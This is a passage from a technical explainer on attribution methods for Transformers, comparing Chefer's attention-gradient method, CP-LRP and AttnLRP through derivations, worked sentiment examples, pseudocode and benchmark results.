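Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, answered that question. They wanted a method for networks that combine text with images, or whose attention connects two different sequences. For ordinary self-attention, the only change was to replace the relevance of each attention weight with the weight itself:

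$$\bar A=I+\mathbb{E}_h\!\left[(\nabla A\odot A)^{+}\right]$$

This is equivalent to computing Gradient×Input with the attention weights as the inputs, removing negative values, and multiplying the results across layers, so it no longer uses any Deep Taylor rule.

The change made almost no difference on the same image classifier. The score rose from 54.2 to 54.6 when the researchers removed the least relevant pixels first, a slight improvement, and from 17.0 to 17.3 when they removed the most relevant first, which is slightly worse. They also removed words from questions about images, using 10,000 examples and two networks. The two versions performed similarly on LXMERT, which has separate attention for text and images, but the simpler version did noticeably better on VisualBERT, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence. Chefer and colleagues concluded that LRP was unnecessary even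 in networks with only self-attention.

The simpler version also needs much less code, because it uses only the attention weights and their gradients, whereas LRP needs a special rule for every layer of the network. The comparison did not include a sentiment classifier, but the word-removal results give little reason to expect relevance to help much more there. At least in this combination, the attention weights and gradients seem to account for most of the benefit that the first paper attributed partly to relevance.

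### What the scores leave out

Neither version can show that a word counts against the predicted class. Both set negative values to zero in every layer, and later steps only add or multiply non-negative numbers. In a mixed review, a heat map for "negative" can highlight the criticism, but it can't give the praise a score below zero. A user can produce a second heat map for "positive", as Chefer and colleagues did with their film reviews. However, the two maps' scores have no common unit, so subtracting one from the other would not give a word's net contribution.

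The scores also do not add up to the logit. In the first method, relevance keeps its total of 1 as it passes through the layers, which is the basis for the paper's claim of conservation. The method then multiplies by gradients, removes negative values and multiplies the matrices together, and these steps do not preserve any total. In the two-layer example, the word scores add up to 1.2, which is unrelated to the logit. The heat map can rank words, but a score of 0.4 does not mean that the word added 0.4 to the logit or made up 40% of it.

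A more theoretical objection to the rescaling is that Chefer and colleagues do not derive it from a root point, and that it restores only the total relevance of the layer, not that of each neuron. Its factors depend on $S_u$ and $S_v$, which are sums over all the elements, so the relevance of unrelated neurons can change the share that one neuron passes to a branch. If $S_v$ is zero while individual elements are not, the formula divides by zero.

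Chefer and colleagues describe their approach as mechanistic and do not claim to prove that it assigns correct shares of relevance. They say that strong theory does not always lead to better results on real data, and that they aimed to improve performance on accepted benchmarks. That aim is reasonable for a tool that ranks words or image patches, but it is less useful to someone who wants to know how much each word contributed to a score.

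### How the method has fared since

Later tests on sentiment classifiers support the method's token rankings more than its theory. *Better Explain Transformers by Illuminating Important Information* (Song, Cui and colleagues, 2024) masked the highest-ranked tokens in reviews, including Yelp customer reviews, and measured the average fall in BERT's confidence in its original prediction.

| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Yelp |
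|---|---|---|---|
| LRP down to the words | 0.336 | 0.288 | 0.163 |
| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.334 | 0.244 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.374 | 0.354 | 0.376 |
| Partial LRP | 0.396 | 0.370 | 0.401 |
| Chefer and colleagues | 0.423 | 0.384 | 0.404 |
| Song and colleagues, random heads | 0.432 | 0.387 | 0.426 |
| Song and colleagues, selected heads | 0.438 | 0.392 | 0.434 |

The Chefer method did better than all four older methods, although its lead over partial LRP on Yelp is negligible and a second measure, based on log-probabilities, reverses it. It isn't entirely clear which version of the Chefer method the row represents. Song and colleagues cite the version without relevance, but they also say that their own method becomes the Chefer method when every head is included, which would describe the original version.

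Song and colleagues' own method keeps the relevance and gradients but uses only heads that attend to a fixed relative position or to grammatically related words, two of the roles identified in the 2019 translation study. They argue that the other heads carry irrelevant information that distorts the explanation. However, choosing the same number of heads at random brought more than half of the improvement on SST-2 and Yelp, so the choice of heads evidently mattered much less than leaving some out.

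Other recent work, including the tests by Eggen and colleagues, also supports combining attention with gradients. *Understanding Video Transformers for Segmentation* (2023), a computer vision survey, described the version without relevance as superior to several other methods for explaining self-attention. InterpretDL, an explanation toolkit, includes that version and describes it as similar to rollout.

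Newer relevance propagation methods have since outperformed both versions in tests run by the newer methods' developers. In 2022, Ali and colleagues used the version without relevance as a baseline and called its performance state of the art, but reported that their own rules beat all existing methods on most tasks. According to Arras and colleagues, AttnLRP gave the best results in a comparison that included both Chefer methods. The newer methods pass relevance back to the word embeddings and keep its sign, so a word can again count against a prediction.

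## What changes if attention weights are treated as constants?

Ali and colleagues traced the failure of Gradient×Input in Transformers to attention heads, which add a covariance to the relevance, and layer normalisation, which removes almost all of the relevance. Their 2022 remedy changes the explanation but not the network's predictions. When they compute an explanation, they treat the attention weights and each normalisation layer's scaling factor as constants, fixed at the values they take for the review being explained. Both operations then become weighted sums, which LRP can already handle.

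Ali and colleagues named the method LRP (AH+LN) after its rules for attention heads and LayerNorm. Achtibat and colleagues called it CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation, and later papers use that name.

### The attention rule

Both rules follow from one short derivation. Suppose an operation computes $y_j=\sum_i a_{ij}x_i$ with constant $a_{ij}$. Under Gradient×Input, the relevance of an output is $R(y_j)=y_j\,\partial f/\partial y_j$, so the derivative $\partial f/\partial y_j$ equals $R(y_j)/y_j$. The chain rule then gives the relevance of an input:

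$$R(x_i)=x_i\sum_j a_{ij}\frac{\partial f}{\partial y_j}=\sum_j\frac{x_i a_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}x_{i'}a_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

The right-hand side is the basic LRP rule, and the shares of each output add up to that output's relevance. In an attention head, the inputs are the value vectors $v_i$ and the constants are the attention weights $p_{ij}$:

$$R(v_i)=\sum_j\frac{v_i\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i'}v_{i'}p_{i'j}}\,R(y_j)$$

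This formula applies to each coordinate of the value vectors separately. The values come from an ordinary linear layer, so the basic rule passes their relevance to the token vectors.

Holding the attention weights constant removes the derivative term that produced the covariance. Doubling the values then doubles the head's output, so $k=1$ in Euler's theorem and the head conserves relevance.

In the two-token head, the weights were 0.8 for "great" and 0.2 for "dull", and the values were 3 and −1. The rule gives "great" a share of 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and "dull" a share of 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2. These sum to the head's output, 2.2. Gradient×Input had given 3.07 and 0.02, which sum to 3.09. "Dull" now counts against the positive output, which matches the result of deleting the word or setting its value to zero.

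Arras and colleagues point out that treating attention weights as constants applies the gate rule from LSTMs, with the attention weight as the gate and the value as the signal.

In a deeper network, a token's share is the product of its weighted value vector and the derivative of the logit. The sign of the share therefore shows whether the token's content raises or lowers the logit for the chosen class.

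### The normalisation rule

Let $\alpha=1/\sqrt{\epsilon+\mathrm{Var}[x]}$ be the scaling factor in layer normalisation. If $\alpha$ is constant, the operation is a weighted sum:

$$y_j=\alpha\,(x_j-\mathbb{E}[x])=\sum_i\alpha\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{1}{N}\right)x_i$$

Here $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $N$ is the number of features in one token's vector, which is 768 in the smaller BERT. Ali and colleagues describe $N$ as the number of tokens, but standard layer normalisation averages over the features of each token separately. Inserting these weights into the basic rule gives

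$$R(x_i)=\sum_j\frac{x_i\left(\delta_{ij}-\frac{1}{N}\right)}{x_j-\mathbb{E}[x]}\,R(y_j)$$

The scaling factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.

For the vector (1, 1, −2), the Gradient×Input shares of the first normalised value added up to zero. The new rule gives 0.47, −0.24 and 0.47, which add up to the value itself, 0.71, apart from rounding. The third input is negative but receives a positive share because it lowers the mean, which puts the first input further above the mean.

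These shares leave out the effect of each input on the standard deviation, which is what had cancelled the relevance under Gradient×Input.

Ali and colleagues introduced the rule as an ad hoc fix. Achtibat and colleagues later derived it from Deep Taylor decomposition by expanding the division step around zero, which is a root because the step outputs zero there. At that point, each output responds only to its own input, so that input receives all of the output's relevance. However, the expansion describes the function poorly. With $\epsilon=10^{-6}$, the slope at zero is 1,000, whereas the scaling factor for a vector with a variance of 1 is about 1. The derivation determines the proportions in which relevance is shared, and LRP then rescales the shares to match the relevance from the layer above.

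In the RMSNorm layers of LLaMA models, which do not subtract a mean, each feature simply passes its relevance down unchanged.

### Implementation

Both rules equal Gradient×Input with certain quantities held constant, so a programmer can implement them by marking those quantities as constants, without coding the formulas themselves. In PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, the command `detach()` does this by leaving a number's value unchanged but stopping the gradient from passing through it.

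```
in every attention head:
    P = softmax(Q K^T / sqrt(d_k))
    Y = detach(P) V

in every layer normalisation:
    s = sqrt(eps + variance(x))
    y = gamma * (x - mean(x)) / detach(s) + beta

to explain a review with input embeddings E:
    f = logit of the chosen class
    G = gradient of f with respect to E
    relevance of token i = sum over k of E[i,k] * G[i,k]
```

The learned scale `gamma` and offset `beta` are already constants. The mean must stay attached, because subtracting it is part of the weighted sum.

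The method is slightly faster than ordinary Gradient×Input because the gradient is computed through fewer paths. On SST-2, Ali and colleagues' explanations took an average of 0.012 seconds each, compared with 0.017 for Gradient×Input and 0.024 for the prediction itself. Their repository, *Official Code Implementation of The Paper : XAI for Transformers*, provides the trained models and experiment scripts for SST-2 and IMDB.

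### Feed-forward activations

The two rules do not cover the activation functions in the feed-forward blocks. Arras and colleagues note that early implementations, including the one from 2022, left these activations untreated and used LRP rules only in the attention blocks. With GELU, the ordinary derivative changes the amount of relevance and can reverse its sign.

The same approach works for GELU, which multiplies its input $x$ by a probability, $\Phi(x)$. If $\Phi(x)$ is held constant, the input receives all of the output's relevance. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the standard rules for Transformers. According to Arras and colleagues, the first LRP implementation for a complete Transformer appeared in 2023.

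Their own implementation includes the activation rule. In their verb-agreement test, it ranked the subject among the top two tokens in 69% of sentences for BERT and 74% for GPT-2, far more often than Gradient×Input did.

Once the attention weights, scaling factors and activation ratios are all fixed, the Transformer becomes a linear function of its input embeddings, plus constants from the biases. A word's relevance is then its embedding multiplied by the weights of this function, as in the additive classifier for "not a great film". Unlike that classifier, the Transformer has a different linear function for each review. Each function reproduces the logit for its own review, but its predictions for an edited review are exact only if the edit changes none of the fixed quantities, and deleting a word usually changes all of them.

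### Does relevance now add up to the logit?

Ali and colleagues also tested CP-LRP for conservation on their SST-2 and handwritten-digit models, where Gradient×Input had failed. The sums of CP-LRP's relevance scores were much closer to the models' outputs, although small deviations remained.

They attribute these deviations to biases in the linear layers. If their feed-forward blocks used GELU, the untreated activations could be another cause. Arras and colleagues suggest checking an implementation by setting all the model's biases to zero, after which the relevances should sum exactly to the logit.

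They also plotted rollout, attention flow and Chefer and colleagues' version without relevance on SST-2, and none of the three conserved the output. Rollout couldn't have, because its scores always sum to 1, whatever the logit is.

The classification and separator tokens receive relevance like any other token. If a user hides them in a heat map, the remaining word scores may add up to more or less than the logit, even when the full total is right.

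### The 2022 tests on film reviews

A correct total does not guarantee that the right words have the highest scores, so Ali and colleagues also tested the ranking in two ways. In the activation test, they replaced every token with an unknown-word token and then restored the original tokens, starting with the most relevant. If the explanation is good, the probability of the correct class should rise quickly, giving a large area under the curve. In the pruning test, they started with the full text and replaced tokens in order of absolute relevance, smallest first. The logits should hardly change at first, so a smaller area under the curve of squared changes is better.

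| Method | Activation, SST-2 | Activation, IMDB | Pruning, SST-2 | Pruning, IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 3.97 | 2.16 |
| Attention weights of the last layer | 0.712 | 0.708 | 2.56 | 1.65 |
| Rollout | 0.713 | 0.738 | 2.43 | 1.04 |
| Chefer and colleagues, without relevance | 0.821 | 0.872 | 2.26 | 1.63 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 2.10 | 0.87 |
| Attention rule alone | 0.855 | 0.911 | 2.02 | 0.77 |
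| Normalisation rule alone | 0.907 | 0.935 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Both rules | 0.908 | 0.939 | 1.56 | 0.65 |

The two rules together had the best score in every column. They also came first in both tests on the seven other datasets, which covered tweets, dialogues, digits and molecules.

Ali and colleagues' classifiers, which used BERT's tokeniser and initial embeddings, were only moderately accurate, reaching 81.3% on SST-2 and 88.1% on IMDB. The LSTM in the earlier deletion tests reached 82.9% on the Stanford treebank. Texts made mostly of unknown-word tokens also don't resemble normal reviews, so the activation curve partly reflects how a model handles unfamiliar input.

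Ali and colleagues also compared heat maps for a positive sentence from SST-2. Most methods highlighted "best" and "virtues", but the last layer's attention weights also emphasised "eastwood". CP-LRP gave the name little relevance, which they considered a more general strategy for detecting sentiment. This makes CP-LRP's explanation plausible but not necessarily faithful to the model, since a model can rely on names, a possibility they examined in a separate case study.

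### Where does the improvement come from?

Most of the improvement came from the normalisation rule. On SST-2, the two rules together raised the activation score by 0.061 over Gradient×Input, and the normalisation rule alone raised it by 0.060. On IMDB, the normalisation rule accounted for 0.015 of the 0.019 gain. It also beat the attention rule on all nine datasets in both tests when each was used alone.

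The attention rule had a less consistent effect. On its own, it raised the activation score on SST-2 by 0.008 but lowered it on IMDB from 0.920 to 0.911. But it improved the IMDB pruning score, where lower is better, from 0.87 to 0.77. The rule apparently made the explanation better at identifying words that hardly matter and worse at ranking the words that support the correct class.

The attention rule helped more once the normalisation rule was in place. Adding it then improved scores in both tests on every dataset, though by at most 0.015 in the activation test. The activation gain on SST-2, from 0.907 to 0.908, is too small to mean much, especially without margins of error. The largest relative gain on film reviews was in the SST-2 pruning test, where the score improved from 1.78 to 1.56.

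One possible reason is that all relevance in BERT must pass through normalisation. Dividing relevance accurately inside an attention head helps little if the next normalisation layer on the way down distorts the result.

The ranking tests do not show that conservation itself caused the improvement. Both tests depend only on the order of the words, and multiplying all of a review's scores by the same positive number would change their sum but not that order. Gradient×Input ranked words better than Chefer and colleagues' method on both film-review datasets, despite failing badly at conservation. The normalisation rule must therefore have helped by changing the scores relative to one another.

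More recent work on language models also shows large improvements without the attention rule. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues wanted to find the internal components that lead a model to complete a sentence such as "Anna and Tom went to the shop. Tom gave a book to" with "Anna". The direct method is activation patching, which replaces one component's activation with its value for a sentence with the names swapped, and measures the effect on the output. This takes a lot of computation because every component needs its own run. A common shortcut estimates these effects from gradients, and *RelP* replaces the gradients with coefficients from LRP.

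*RelP* compared its estimates with the measured effects on 100 pairs of prompts. For the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation was 0.006 with ordinary gradients and 0.956 with the LRP coefficients. The experiments left out the attention rule but used rules for both normalisation and activation functions, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of normalisation. It also concerns internal components rather than the words of a review.

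### Queries and keys receive nothing

If attention weights are treated as constants, the explanation leaves out how the network computed them. According to You et al., the attention weights, queries and keys all receive zero relevance. A word can still receive relevance through its value vector and the residual connections, but its score excludes any influence it has on where the network attends.

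In the two-token head, deleting "dull" raises the output from 2.2 to 3, an increase of 0.8. The relevance of −0.2 accounts for only a quarter of that increase, the part that would come from setting the value of "dull" to zero while keeping the attention weights fixed. The other 0.6 arises because deleting "dull" raises the attention weight on "great" from 0.8 to 1.

As with LSTM gates, a word that affects the output only through the attention weights receives no relevance. Suppose an attention head processes "not great", with a value of 0 for "not" and 3 for "great", and both words match the query equally. Each gets an attention weight of 0.5, so the output is 1.5. CP-LRP assigns 1.5 to "great" and 0 to "not". These scores sum to the output, but they don't reflect that deleting "not" would double it to 3.

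CP-LRP therefore shows which content the network used, but not why it attended to that content. A high score for "great" means that information from its vector raised the logit, but the attention to "great" could be due to the word itself or to another word. In the upper layers of BERT, the classification token's query already contains information from the whole review, so many words could have affected where it attended.

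Treating attention weights as constants may matter little if a model handles context mainly through its value vectors. You et al. cite earlier work in which Transformers performed surprisingly well with fixed patterns in place of learned attention, which suggests that much of the information lies in the values and later layers. They also found that CP-LRP agreed better with leave-one-out scores than a method that passes relevance to queries and keys.

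The omission is more serious for someone studying the attention mechanism itself. Achtibat and colleagues point out that CP-LRP cannot be used to analyse the layers that compute the keys. A researcher could use it to find a head that copies sentiment from "great" to the classification token, but would need another method to find which features of "great" made the head attend to it.

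## Should relevance also flow through the softmax, queries and keys?

Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP in 2024. Unlike CP-LRP, it gives relevance to the queries and keys. It uses the same normalisation rule as CP-LRP and passes an activation function's relevance to its only input, but it no longer treats attention weights as constants. Half of a head's relevance goes to the values and half to the attention weights, and some of the second half continues through the softmax to the queries and keys.

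This second route needs two more rules, one for products of quantities that both depend on the text and one for the softmax.

### Splitting products equally

In a product $z=ab$, the first-order Taylor terms for $a$ and $b$ both equal $z$, so ordinary propagation doubles the relevance. Dividing the relevance in proportion to these terms gives each factor half, or $1/N$ when there are $N$ factors. The Shapley value gives the same rule if a missing factor counts as zero, because the product is then zero whichever factor is missing.

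An attention head's output is a sum of such products. AttnLRP first divides the relevance among the products with the epsilon rule and then halves each share:

$$R(p_{ij})=\sum_k\frac{p_{ij}\,v_{ik}}{2\,y_{jk}+\epsilon}\,R(y_{jk})$$

Here $k$ runs over the coordinates of the value vectors. The value $v_{ik}$ receives the same terms, summed over $j$ instead of $k$. The match between a query and a key is also a sum of products, so the same rule applies to it.

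The equal split had a poor record before 2024. In the LSTM tests on film reviews, it ranked words no better than chance, and its shares depend on the order in which a network multiplies. It may have failed in the LSTM tests because a sigmoid gate outputs 0.5 for an input of zero, while LRP passes all of the gate's relevance to that input. A softmax also has a positive output when its inputs are zero, but AttnLRP accounts for this.

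### The softmax rule

A softmax output is never zero, so the function has no root point. Achtibat and colleagues expand it around the actual matches instead. If $p_j$ is now the attention weight of token $j$ for one query, and $m_i$ is the match of token $i$ with that query, the expansion is

$$p_j=\sum_i p_j(\delta_{ij}-p_i)\,m_i+b_j$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i=j$ and 0 otherwise, and $b_j$ is the part that the first-order terms do not explain. Each term takes a share of $R(p_j)$ equal to its size divided by $p_j$. The $p_j$ cancels, and adding up what a match receives from all the weights gives

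$$R(m_i)=m_i\Big(R(p_i)-p_i\sum_j R(p_j)\Big)$$

AttnLRP assigns the rest of the relevance to the constant $b_j$ and does not pass it on. Earlier rules that assigned this relevance to the matches instead could produce extremely large scores.

The bracket is positive if more attention to token $i$ would raise the score. The rule then multiplies it by the match, which is positive if the token's key fits the query and negative if it does not.

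### The two-token head under both methods

In the earlier example, "great" had a value of 3 and an attention weight of 0.8, and "dull" had a value of −1 and a weight of 0.2. The head's output was 2.2. Each token's key equaled its value, and multiplying the keys by a query of 0.3466 gave matches of 1.04 and −0.35.

AttnLRP sends half of the 2.2 to the values, 1.2 to "great" and −0.1 to "dull". The attention weights receive the same amounts. The softmax rule then gives the matches

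$$R(m_{\text{great}})=1.04\,(1.2-0.8\times1.1)=0.33$$

$$R(m_{\text{dull}})=-0.35\,(-0.1-0.2\times1.1)=0.11$$

The matches receive 0.44 of the 1.1 relevance that reached the weights, and the constant part of the softmax absorbs the other 0.66. Each match splits its relevance equally between its key and the query.

| | Through the value | Through the key | AttnLRP | CP-LRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| great | 1.20 | 0.17 | 1.37 | 2.4 |
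| dull | −0.10 | 0.06 | −0.04 | −0.2 |
| Query | | | 0.22 | 0 |
| Absorbed by the softmax | | | 0.66 | 0 |
| Sum before rounding | | | 2.2 | 2.2 |

The shares differ because CP-LRP treats the head's attention as fixed and measures what each token's content added to the output. AttnLRP also measures how each token's match affected the attention, compared with a match of zero. "Dull" has a negative match, so it received less attention than it would have with a match of zero. This raised the output, so its key receives positive relevance, which cancels about half of the negative relevance of its value.

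Deleting "dull" raises the output by 0.8. CP-LRP gives the word a relevance of −0.2 and AttnLRP gives it −0.04, so both underestimate the effect of deletion, AttnLRP by more. Deleting a token removes it from the softmax entirely, whereas a token with a match of zero still gets some attention.

However, AttnLRP can detect a word that acts only through attention. In the "not great" example, "not" had a value of 0 and "great" a value of 3, and both received a weight of 0.5. CP-LRP gave "not" no relevance. If both matches are 1, AttnLRP gives "not" −0.19 and "great" 0.94, and the softmax absorbs the remaining 0.75. The negative sign is right, since "not" takes attention away from "great".

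But this result depends on the level of the matches. If both are 0, "not" again gets no relevance, and if both are −1, it gets +0.19. The attention weights and the output are the same in all three cases, because a softmax depends only on the differences between matches. Relevance that reaches a word through its key is therefore harder to interpret than relevance that reaches it through its value.

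In a full network, the query's share of the relevance passes to the token that produced the query, and from there to the words that shaped that token in earlier layers. In the last layer of a BERT classifier, the token that produced the query is the classification token.

### Results on film reviews

Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP on LLaMA 2-7b, a generative model. They kept its weights fixed and trained one linear layer to classify IMDB reviews, reaching 93% accuracy. They then explained 4,000 predictions with each method.

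To score an explanation, they set the tokens' embeddings to zero, one after another, and recorded the logit at each step. They did this once starting with the most relevant token and once starting with the least relevant. The score is the average logit in the second run minus the average logit in the first.

For example, when the additive classifier reads "not a great film", removing "great", "film", "a" and "not" in that order takes its score from 0.9 to −1.1, −1.2, −1.2 and 0, an average of −0.52 over the five values. The opposite order gives 0.9, 2.1, 2.1, 2.0 and 0, an average of 1.42. The explanation's score is the difference between the two averages, 1.94. A random order scores about zero on average, and a negative score means a method ranks words worse than chance.

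| Method | IMDB | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | −0.01 | −0.07 |
| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Gradient×Input | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Gradient-weighted rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

The Wikipedia column is for next-word predictions. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient over several inputs between zero and the actual input. Gradient-weighted rollout is Chefer and colleagues' version without relevance. The standard errors on IMDB are about 0.05, so AttnLRP's lead is not due to a chance selection of reviews. Scores can't be compared across columns because they depend on the scale of the logits.

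Gradient×Input did far worse here than in the 2022 tests on smaller Transformers, where it was one of the better methods. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to gradients becoming noisy in networks with many layers. The test also favors methods that give negative scores to words that count against the prediction, because those are the best words to remove early in the second run. Gradient-weighted rollout is at a disadvantage because it cannot produce negative scores.

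The largest gap between the two LRP methods appeared on Mixtral 8x7b, a language model that uses a softmax to send each token to a few of several feed-forward networks, called experts. When the model answered questions about short passages, AttnLRP's highest-scoring token was part of the correct answer in 96% of cases, compared with 50% for CP-LRP and 91% for gradient-weighted rollout. For example, when the model answered that Normandy is in France, CP-LRP gave the most relevance to "Normandy" and AttnLRP gave the most to "France". This tests plausibility, since the model may have relied on both words.

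### How much does the softmax route add?

AttnLRP's lead over CP-LRP comes from its treatment of feed-forward blocks as well as attention. In LLaMA 2, these blocks also contain a product, $\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1x)\odot W_2x$, where the first factor gates the second and SiLU is a smooth activation function similar to GELU. Ali and colleagues had not discussed such blocks, so Achtibat and colleagues extended CP-LRP by treating the gate as a constant. AttnLRP instead divides the relevance equally between the two factors.

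They then replaced CP-LRP's rules with AttnLRP's one type of layer at a time.

| Rules | LLaMA 2, IMDB | LLaMA 2, Wikipedia | Mixtral, answer ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP-LRP throughout | 1.72 | 7.85 | 50% |
| AttnLRP in attention | 2.09 | 9.49 | 70% |
| Also in gated feed-forward blocks | 2.50 | 10.93 | 78% |
| Also in the choice of experts | – | – | 96% |

On IMDB, the attention rules account for slightly less than half of the total gain (0.37 of 0.78). BERT has no gated blocks, so a BERT classifier could benefit only from the attention rules. On Flan-T5-XL, which Achtibat and colleagues describe as having only standard attention and feed-forward layers, AttnLRP placed the answer first in 94% of cases and CP-LRP in 91%.

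Sending relevance through the softmax made even less difference for images. On an image classifier, the original CP-LRP scored 2.53. When Achtibat and colleagues changed its rule for linear layers to give positive contributions more weight, it scored 6.06, and AttnLRP with the same change scored 6.19. They recommend not sending relevance through the softmax in such models if speed is important.

*Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) found a similarly small effect in a model that predicts how cells respond to interventions. Replacing AttnLRP with the constant-attention rule in one part of the model barely changed the gene ranking, with rank correlations of 0.999 and 0.946 in two comparisons.

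The verb-agreement test by Arras and colleagues gave mixed results. The table shows how often the subject ranked among the top two tokens.

| Method | BERT (base) | GPT-2 (small) | Llama 3.2 (1B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention weights | 69% | 74% | 69% |
| AttnLRP | 78% | 71% | 88% |

A larger version of each model showed the same pattern. Arras and colleagues could not explain why AttnLRP did worse on GPT-2, whose components are similar to those of the other models. Some of Llama's large improvement may come from its gated blocks, but BERT has no gated blocks, so the attention rules seem to help on BERT.

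Passing relevance through the softmax is therefore best justified for LLaMA-type models and for research on attention. These results suggest at most a modest benefit for ranking the words of a review with an ordinary BERT classifier.

### Computing cost and software

Like other forms of LRP, AttnLRP needs only one forward and one backward pass. Its disadvantage is memory use, because the backward pass needs the activations from the forward pass. Storing only some activations and recomputing the others makes memory use grow with the square root of the number of layers, but requires a second forward pass. Even so, Achtibat and colleagues could not explain a 70-billion-parameter model on a text of 4,096 tokens with four 40-gigabyte graphics processors, whereas methods that remove tokens could run on the same machine.

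They also released LXT (*Layer-wise Relevance Propagation eXplains Transformers*), software for AttnLRP. It includes an efficient version and a slower one that calculates every rule explicitly. The code has an open-source licence, but according to its documentation, LRP is patented and free only for personal and scientific use. A company would need to check the patent terms before using LXT to explain its own classifier.

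Arras and colleagues simplified the implementation in 2025. They showed that AttnLRP, like CP-LRP, equals Gradient×Input with a few changes to the forward pass. For a product, the program calculates half of the result normally and the other half as a constant:

```
half(z) = 0.5 * z + detach(0.5 * z)

in every attention head:
    P = softmax(half(Q K^T) / sqrt(d_k))
    Y = half(P V)

in every gated feed-forward block:
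    h = half(act(W1 x) * (W2 x))
```

`half(z)` still equals $z$, so the prediction does not change. But its gradient is half as large, so each factor receives half of the relevance. The softmax needs no change, because AttnLRP's softmax rule is the same as Gradient×Input. The normalisation layers and activation functions need the same detached factors as in CP-LRP. This version ran 1.8 to 2.0 times as fast as the original software on BERT and 1.5 to 1.6 times as fast on Llama 3.2.

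Both implementations require a programmer to find and modify the right layers in each new model. *Always Keep Your Promises* (Lee and Millan Arias, 2025) presents DynamicLRP, a program that avoids this step by attaching a rule to each basic operation, such as an addition or a matrix product, instead of to each type of layer. DynamicLRP follows the graph of operations that libraries such as PyTorch already record to compute gradients.

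The graph lacks some of the values that LRP needs. For an addition $c=a+b$, PyTorch does not store $a$ and $b$ because both derivatives are 1, but LRP needs them to divide the relevance of a residual connection between its two branches. When DynamicLRP reaches such an operation, it creates a placeholder, which Lee and Millan Arias call a promise, and searches further down the graph for stored values from which it can recompute $a$ and $b$. It then divides the relevance.

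The program's rules for 47 types of operation covered 31,440 of the 31,465 operations in 15 models, including RoBERTa, Llama 3.2 and Mamba, a language model that does not use attention. On an image classifier, the program matched AttnLRP's faithfulness score and ran about 60% faster, but used about 70% more memory. That experiment skipped the softmax, so it did not test the route through queries and keys.

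High coverage means only that almost every operation has a rule. The rule Lee and Millan Arias suggest for additions divides relevance according to absolute size, so evidence against a prediction appears to support it, as in Bach and colleagues' 2015 counterexample. This would be a serious fault in a sentiment explanation.

### Relevance for positions

Queries and keys also carry information about word order. BERT adds position embeddings to its input, while LLaMA models use rotary encodings, which rotate every query and key in every layer by angles that depend on the token's position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are.

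*Revisiting LRP* extends AttnLRP so that positions also receive relevance. In a model that adds position embeddings, the epsilon rule divides each coordinate's relevance between the token and its position. If the token contributes 0.6 and the position 0.2, a relevance of 0.4 is divided into 0.3 and 0.1. With rotary encodings, each rotated query or key is the product of a rotation matrix and the original vector, so the equal split gives the matrix half of the relevance. The method adds the position shares from all layers to the token's score. CP-LRP could not give rotary positions any relevance.

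The researchers tested three LLaMA-type classifiers on IMDB, using two measures in each of two token-replacement tests. Their method beat AttnLRP in 11 of the 12 comparisons. In one of the tests on LLaMA 2-7b, the area under the activation curve was 0.796 for their method and 0.779 for AttnLRP. Scores based on positions alone reached 0.771, almost as high as AttnLRP's.

A rotation matrix receives half of the relevance of the query or key that it rotates, whatever the reason for that relevance. If "great" has a highly relevant key because of its meaning, its position also receives a high score. High position scores therefore don't show that word order matters almost as much as the words.

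Much of the improvement also depends on discarding negative contributions before summing over layers and coordinates. When the method did not collect positive contributions separately in each layer, the area under the curve fell to 0.759, below that of AttnLRP. Because the method discards negative contributions, its final scores cannot show that a word counts against a class, and they do not add up to the logit.

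### Uses inside large language models

AttnLRP also produces a relevance score for every internal neuron. Achtibat and colleagues used these scores to study why Phi-1.5, a small language model, completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic". One of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold weather. When they switched it off and strongly activated another neuron associated with sweets, the model's completion placed ice bears in a candy store. Interventions like this test relevance scores more directly than heat maps do, but one example does not show how often the scores are right.

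*CRANE* (Le and Li, 2026) ran a more systematic test on LLaMA 2-7b. It used AttnLRP to find neurons whose relevance was concentrated in one language, then set their outputs to zero. Masking the neurons selected for Vietnamese reduced accuracy on a Vietnamese reading test from 37% to 22%. Accuracy also fell from 46% to 35% in English and from 35% to 28% in Chinese, so the neurons were not specific to Vietnamese. Masking neurons selected by how often they were active had almost no effect. But masking the neurons that AttnLRP selected for Chinese reduced Chinese accuracy less than masking randomly chosen neurons did.

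*Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) analyses why language models fail on realistic tasks by calculating how relevance passes between the internal vectors of neighbouring layers and drawing the result as a graph. *Attribution-Guided Continual Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) extends the equal split to a model's parameters and uses their relevance to guide further training. However, it passes relevance through the softmax unchanged, one of the rules that Achtibat and colleagues found to be numerically unstable.

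*Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* uses AttnLRP to change a model's answers as it generates them. Models that answer questions about pictures sometimes rely too much on the text and describe objects that are not there. Before each token is produced, the method adjusts the model's keys and values in several small steps to increase the relevance of the image, with a penalty to keep the predictions close to the originals. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, average accuracy on yes-or-no questions about objects in photographs rose from 79.8% to 87.9%. In a separate analysis of 100 examples, the image's share of the relevance rose from 10% to 17%.

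These results suggest that the total relevance of an image reflects how much the model uses it. They are weaker evidence that the score of any single token reflects how much the model uses that token, since the adjustment could improve answers just by giving the whole image more influence. The method also takes a lot of computation, because each step requires the derivative of the relevance scores, which are already computed from derivatives.

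## Do relevance scores predict what happens when words are removed?

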